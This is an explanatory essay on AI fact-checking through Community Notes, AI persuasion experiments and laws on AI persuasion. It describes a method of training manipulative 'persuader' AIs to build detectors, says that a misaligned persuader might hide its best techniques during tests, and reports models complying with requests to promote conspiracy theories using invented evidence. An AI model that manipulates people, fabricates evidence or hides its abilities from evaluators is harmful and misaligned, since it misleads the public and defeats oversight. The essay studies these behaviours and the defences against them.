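The tool for adding context already exists on one platform. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The scoring algorithm predicts each rating roughly as

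rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over another. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, and these estimates closely match the political left and right. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score.

In a simplified version of the model without μ and iᵤ, viewpoint is −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. If 90 people on the left call a note helpful and 10 on the right call it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9 but its helpfulness score is only 0.5, because the model attributes the rest to viewpoint. A note that averages 0.8 on both sides scores 0.8. The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

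X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system wrote no note on 36 per cent of the posts it retrieved. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, each labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

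Raters in the political centre rated human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.10 higher. The AI advantage was almost as large among raters on the left but only about 0.01 among those on the right, although Li and Bakker present it as an advantage across the political spectrum.

Even so, X showed the public only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI ones. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on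 the same post, the two notes tied 71 per cent of the time.

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found the opposite pattern. X showed 18.0 per cent of the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, against 8.9 per cent of human notes. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Purnell counted human notes on every kind of post, including ones that few people saw, while AI writers could choose only from posts that users had flagged.

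Purnell also found that, among notes that got a final verdict, raters judged 88.8 per cent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 per cent of the human ones. The same calculation with Li and Bakker's figures gives about 92 and 81 per cent, so AI notes did better on this measure in both studies. But the measure leaves out most notes, including those that the algorithm blocked because only one political side liked them.

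### Does "helpful" mean true?

None of these results directly measures accuracy. Raters can tag a note with reasons for their rating, and in the trial they credited AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human notes. But among ratings below "helpful", they tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0 and 22.6 per cent, not a significant difference) and as unnecessary more often (36.6 and 25.7 per cent). The AI writer sometimes took jokes, satire and opinions literally and corrected them. Purnell describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed the joke.

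Some evidence suggests that helpful notes tend to be true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But people, not AI, wrote those notes, and the subject has plenty of authoritative sources. The trial's AI writer also did particularly well on health, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

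The link between helpfulness and truth could weaken as AI writers learn to write notes that raters like. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's owner, SpaceXAI, describe the platform's own AI writer. It produced 52 per cent of the notes that X showed in June 2026. One of its two writing models learned from what people had previously found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will like a draft, and can reject it before anyone sees it. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts that the note will fail.

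This saves volunteers' time, and the AI writer compares pictures and video in posts with the sources it cites, which should catch some errors. But such a system learns not to write true notes that anger one side. Purnell finds that the cross-party rule already holds back corrections on war and politics, where they may matter most. Independent fact-checkers could measure how far helpfulness ratings differ from accuracy by grading a random sample of AI drafts, including those the system rejected or deleted.

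The AI notes also come from few sources, with seven accounts writing about three-quarters of them in Purnell's data. Indicator, a publication about online deception, complained that power over the notes was passing to a "tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but by June the largest AI writer belonged to X itself. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI notes. Human raters still decide which notes X shows, but on those posts they had no human-written notes to choose from.

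People's attention is also limited. Since February 2026, X has let people rate notes that its Grok model drafts and suggest changes, and Grok can then revise the notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that the feedback made them more helpful. Suggestions that challenged a note's main claim helped most. Yet X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and too little human participation was a key reason. Purnell suggests adding AI raters trained on human ratings from across the political spectrum, whose ratings would count for less than people's. They would speed up rating, but they would mostly predict what people would say, so they could share the blind spots of an AI writer trained on the same ratings.

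### Launching early without locking in trust

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that once AI tools are easy to build, getting people to use and trust the right ones will be a bigger obstacle. More computing can quickly produce a better fact-checker, but it can't give the fact-checker a ten-year track record or make political opponents agree to use it. Forethought therefore sees value in getting people to use early versions, even imperfect ones, so that they become familiar with the tools and developers learn what goes wrong.

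The danger is trust lock-in, where tools that don't deserve trust keep it because people already rely on them. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral and use it to manipulate people. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre tool simply arrives first, gains users, and then promotes itself and criticizes its rivals because that is good for business. The risk is greatest for tools that judge misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible groups tend to have more of both. Automation would let anyone with enough computing power build one.

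Forethought doubts that launching early makes lock-in more likely, since some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. If everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, people who don't worry about it will get that advantage. This is a good argument for launching a tool that is better than its likely competitors, but a weaker one for launching a mediocre tool, because careful developers can also end up with users who won't switch when something better appears.

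Forethought's main safeguard is to make tools open to inspection, so that audits can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also suggests that groups with good incentives but little money should publicly evaluate tools instead of building their own. Outsiders can already do some of this with Community Notes. X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code, so Li and Bakker and Purnell could study AI writers without the company's permission. It has also released the code for its own AI writer. Outsiders can see how X decides which notes to show, but they still have to check whether the notes are true.

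## Limiting AI persuasion through experiments and law

The last group of projects in Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought aims for what the essay calls asymmetric persuasion, meaning that an AI is better at convincing people of true claims than of false ones. Restricting all persuasion wouldn't achieve this, because an AI uses the same skills to correct false beliefs as to spread them. Such a restriction would also stop it from talking someone out of a dangerous medical myth.

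AI may not become better at persuading people of true things than false ones by itself. Finnveden points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. A developer who trains on the easier measure may get an AI that can argue for true and false claims alike. In 2024, Finnveden found one encouraging evaluation, in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things.

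### Learning to detect manipulation

Finnveden recommends a method from Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). It works as follows:

1. In a secure environment, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of various statements, some true and some false. The developers know which are which, and the AI may manipulate people if that works.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms that people can understand.
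3. Developers train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques.
4. The persuader tries again, this time on people who have a detector to help them. The cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding new techniques.

Davidson calls a technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, as emotional appeals probably do. Deductive reasoning is asymmetric because it should work much better for truths. Detectors can warn users about symmetric techniques, and developers can train ordinary chatbots to avoid them.

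A warning could include a number, such as "a deceptive AI is three times as likely to argue this way as a truthful one". Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an adviser is misleading them. The warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25 per cent chance, which is a reason to check the advice but not to reject it.

Developers would release only AIs that they hadn't trained to manipulate, along with detectors that could already recognize the latest manipulation techniques. Davidson expects truthful persuaders to adopt whatever techniques the detectors associate with truth, and dishonest persuaders to imitate them. The outcome then depends on whether the detectors improve faster than the imitations.

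Davidson acknowledges that the method has limits. An AI can mislead by omission, for example by never saying anything good about a group it is trying to undermine. No single message would reveal this. A misaligned persuader might also hide its best techniques during the tests. The list of techniques would help manipulators if it leaked before the defences were ready. He also doubts that the method would work on AI far more intelligent than people.

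Past-casting doesn't work on human participants, because they already know how the old events turned out. Experiments on how AI advice affects people's forecasts therefore have to wait for new events, which Finnveden sees as a reason to start soon.

### Judging a rule by its side effects

The same kind of experiment can test a proposed law. Finnveden would check whether a rule makes it harder for AI to instil false beliefs, and how much less useful it makes the AI for honest purposes. In this invented example, people answer 50 per cent of questions correctly without help:

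| | With an honest adviser | With a misleading adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 30% |
| Compulsory citations | 78% | 45% |
| Very short messages only | 60% | 40% |

Without a rule, the misleading adviser lowers accuracy by 20 points. Compulsory citations reduce that drop to 5 points, removing three-quarters of the harm. They also reduce the honest adviser's benefit from 30 points to 28, a loss of about 7 per cent. The limit on message length removes only half of the harm, and it also removes two-thirds of the benefit.

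Whether a rule is worthwhile also depends on how common misleading advisers are. The citation rule raises accuracy by 15 points in misleading conversations and lowers it by 2 in honest ones, so it improves average accuracy if more than about 12 per cent of conversations are misleading. The length limit raises accuracy by 10 points in misleading conversations and lowers it by 20 in honest ones, so it helps only if more than two-thirds of conversations are misleading.

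Real advisers have produced a similar pattern. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people ten questions with two possible answers each. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right, compared with 82.4 per cent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, had smaller effects in both directions (78.0 and 62.4 per cent).

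The misleading AI changed the score by more points, but people working alone would have given more correct answers than wrong ones, so it had more answers to spoil than the honest AI had to fix. On balance, the honest AI fixed about 41 per cent of the mistakes people would have made alone, while the misleading one spoiled about 22 per cent of their correct answers. Quiz takers also got better at resisting Claude's wrong answers during the quiz, but not its right ones. This looks like an advantage for truth, though some of it probably comes from people already knowing something about the questions, and they would know less about an unfamiliar policy dispute.

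### How persuasive AI has become

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points relative to a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

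Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

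The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This strengthens the case for requiring accuracy, since honest persuaders may lose little persuasiveness.

Finnveden predicted that AI would become significantly better than humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points. After paid preparation, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

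The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under this limit. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, rather than from any special insight into people. A legal limit on speed and length might remove that advantage, but the experiment can't show how much it would hinder honest advisers, because the participants discussed policy opinions, which have no agreed right answers.

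AI also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money. When people could donate from a £1 bonus, AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The evidence supports Finnveden's forecast for text conversations between strangers, but a single chat rarely seems to change someone's politics permanently. Most voters also won't spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. An assistant that people consult every day could have more influence because it has many more chances to persuade them.

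### Does truth have an advantage?

Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. Fact-checks classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference was not significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

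The researchers then tried a simple rule, which was to tell the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments:

| Change in belief, out of 100 | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

This rule does well on Finnveden's test. It cut the misleading effect by about 62 per cent and the honest effect by about 15 per cent, though the second drop could be due to chance. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was meant to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts.

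When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of its usual effect. It could choose true facts that sounded suspicious and leave out the context, which compulsory citations wouldn't prevent.

A propagandist also wouldn't tell an AI to be truthful, so the rule would have to come from developers or the law. In the last experiment, the researchers asked four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can build an AI that favours the truth.

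The truth had an advantage in some other respects. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Arguing against a theory also had a much larger effect on which social media posts people said they would share. When a second AI corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came immediately, from researchers who had the whole conversation, and someone misled in a private chat may never get one.

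### What the law covers

Finnveden isn't sure what legislation should look like, but suggests starting with cases where a political campaign pays for AI to talk with voters. The law could require the AI to cite a source for every claim, or to take consistent positions with different people. He thinks it would plausibly be good if this made campaign chatbots less engaging. The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, makes advertisers name their sponsors and restricts targeting based on personal data, but it doesn't require citations or consistent positions.

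The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it treats AI designed to influence how people vote as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management and record-keeping. But an amendment has delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where significant harm is likely. A regulator would struggle to prove such harm from one voter's changed opinion about rail fares, especially if most of the chatbot's claims were accurate.

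In the United States, a citation rule would face a serious free-speech challenge. The First Amendment protects political speech especially strongly, and it also protects some lies. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. A consistency rule might be easier to defend if it covered only direct contradictions, such as telling one voter that a candidate supports a tax and another that she opposes it. A campaign could still talk to farmers about farming and to nurses about hospitals. In the experiments that found a small effect from tailored arguments, the AI kept the same position throughout, so they don't show that a consistency rule is unnecessary.

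**Paid influence over answers.** Finnveden would make it harder for one organisation to pay another to change what its chatbot tells people, or ban such deals. Consumer law in the EU and the United States already treats disguised advertising as deceptive. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and not to let them influence the answers. That promise is company policy, which OpenAI can change. Disclosure rules don't stop an openly sponsored chatbot from giving biased advice, and a ban on paid deals wouldn't stop a company from making its chatbot favour its own products.

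**Disclosure.** Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious (summarised in *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might take them for human.

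These laws make it harder for one campaign to pose as thousands of citizens, but they may not make its arguments much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

**Watermarks.** The AI Act also requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The law firm Cobalt says systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes or text on matters of public interest must label them. But Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, says AI-assisted content is exempt if a person reviews it before publication. A campaign could therefore have its staff approve AI-written articles and publish them without a label.

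People who run their own models can also leave out the watermarks. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, and raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Rules for large AI companies won't cover everyone who can do this. A watermark also doesn't show whether text is accurate, so an AI-written Community Note and a piece of AI propaganda could carry the same one.

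A more direct approach would be to forbid AI from stating blatant falsehoods. Finnveden thinks this could work if the judges were reasonable and the threshold was high, but warns that it could be very bad if it became a tool for pushing political agendas. A government could start by banning claims that the Earth is flat and later ban criticism of its economic record. Even a fair ban would not stop AI from misleading people with true statements.

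His August essay also proposes norms that depend less on the government deciding what is true. Companies would publish the principles their AIs use to decide what to say. Independent evaluators would run lie-detection tests on the models and check whether the models contradict themselves across audiences. An evaluator can spot a contradiction without knowing which answer is correct. But an AI that told everyone the same falsehood would pass that check, so evaluators would also need to test it on questions with known answers.
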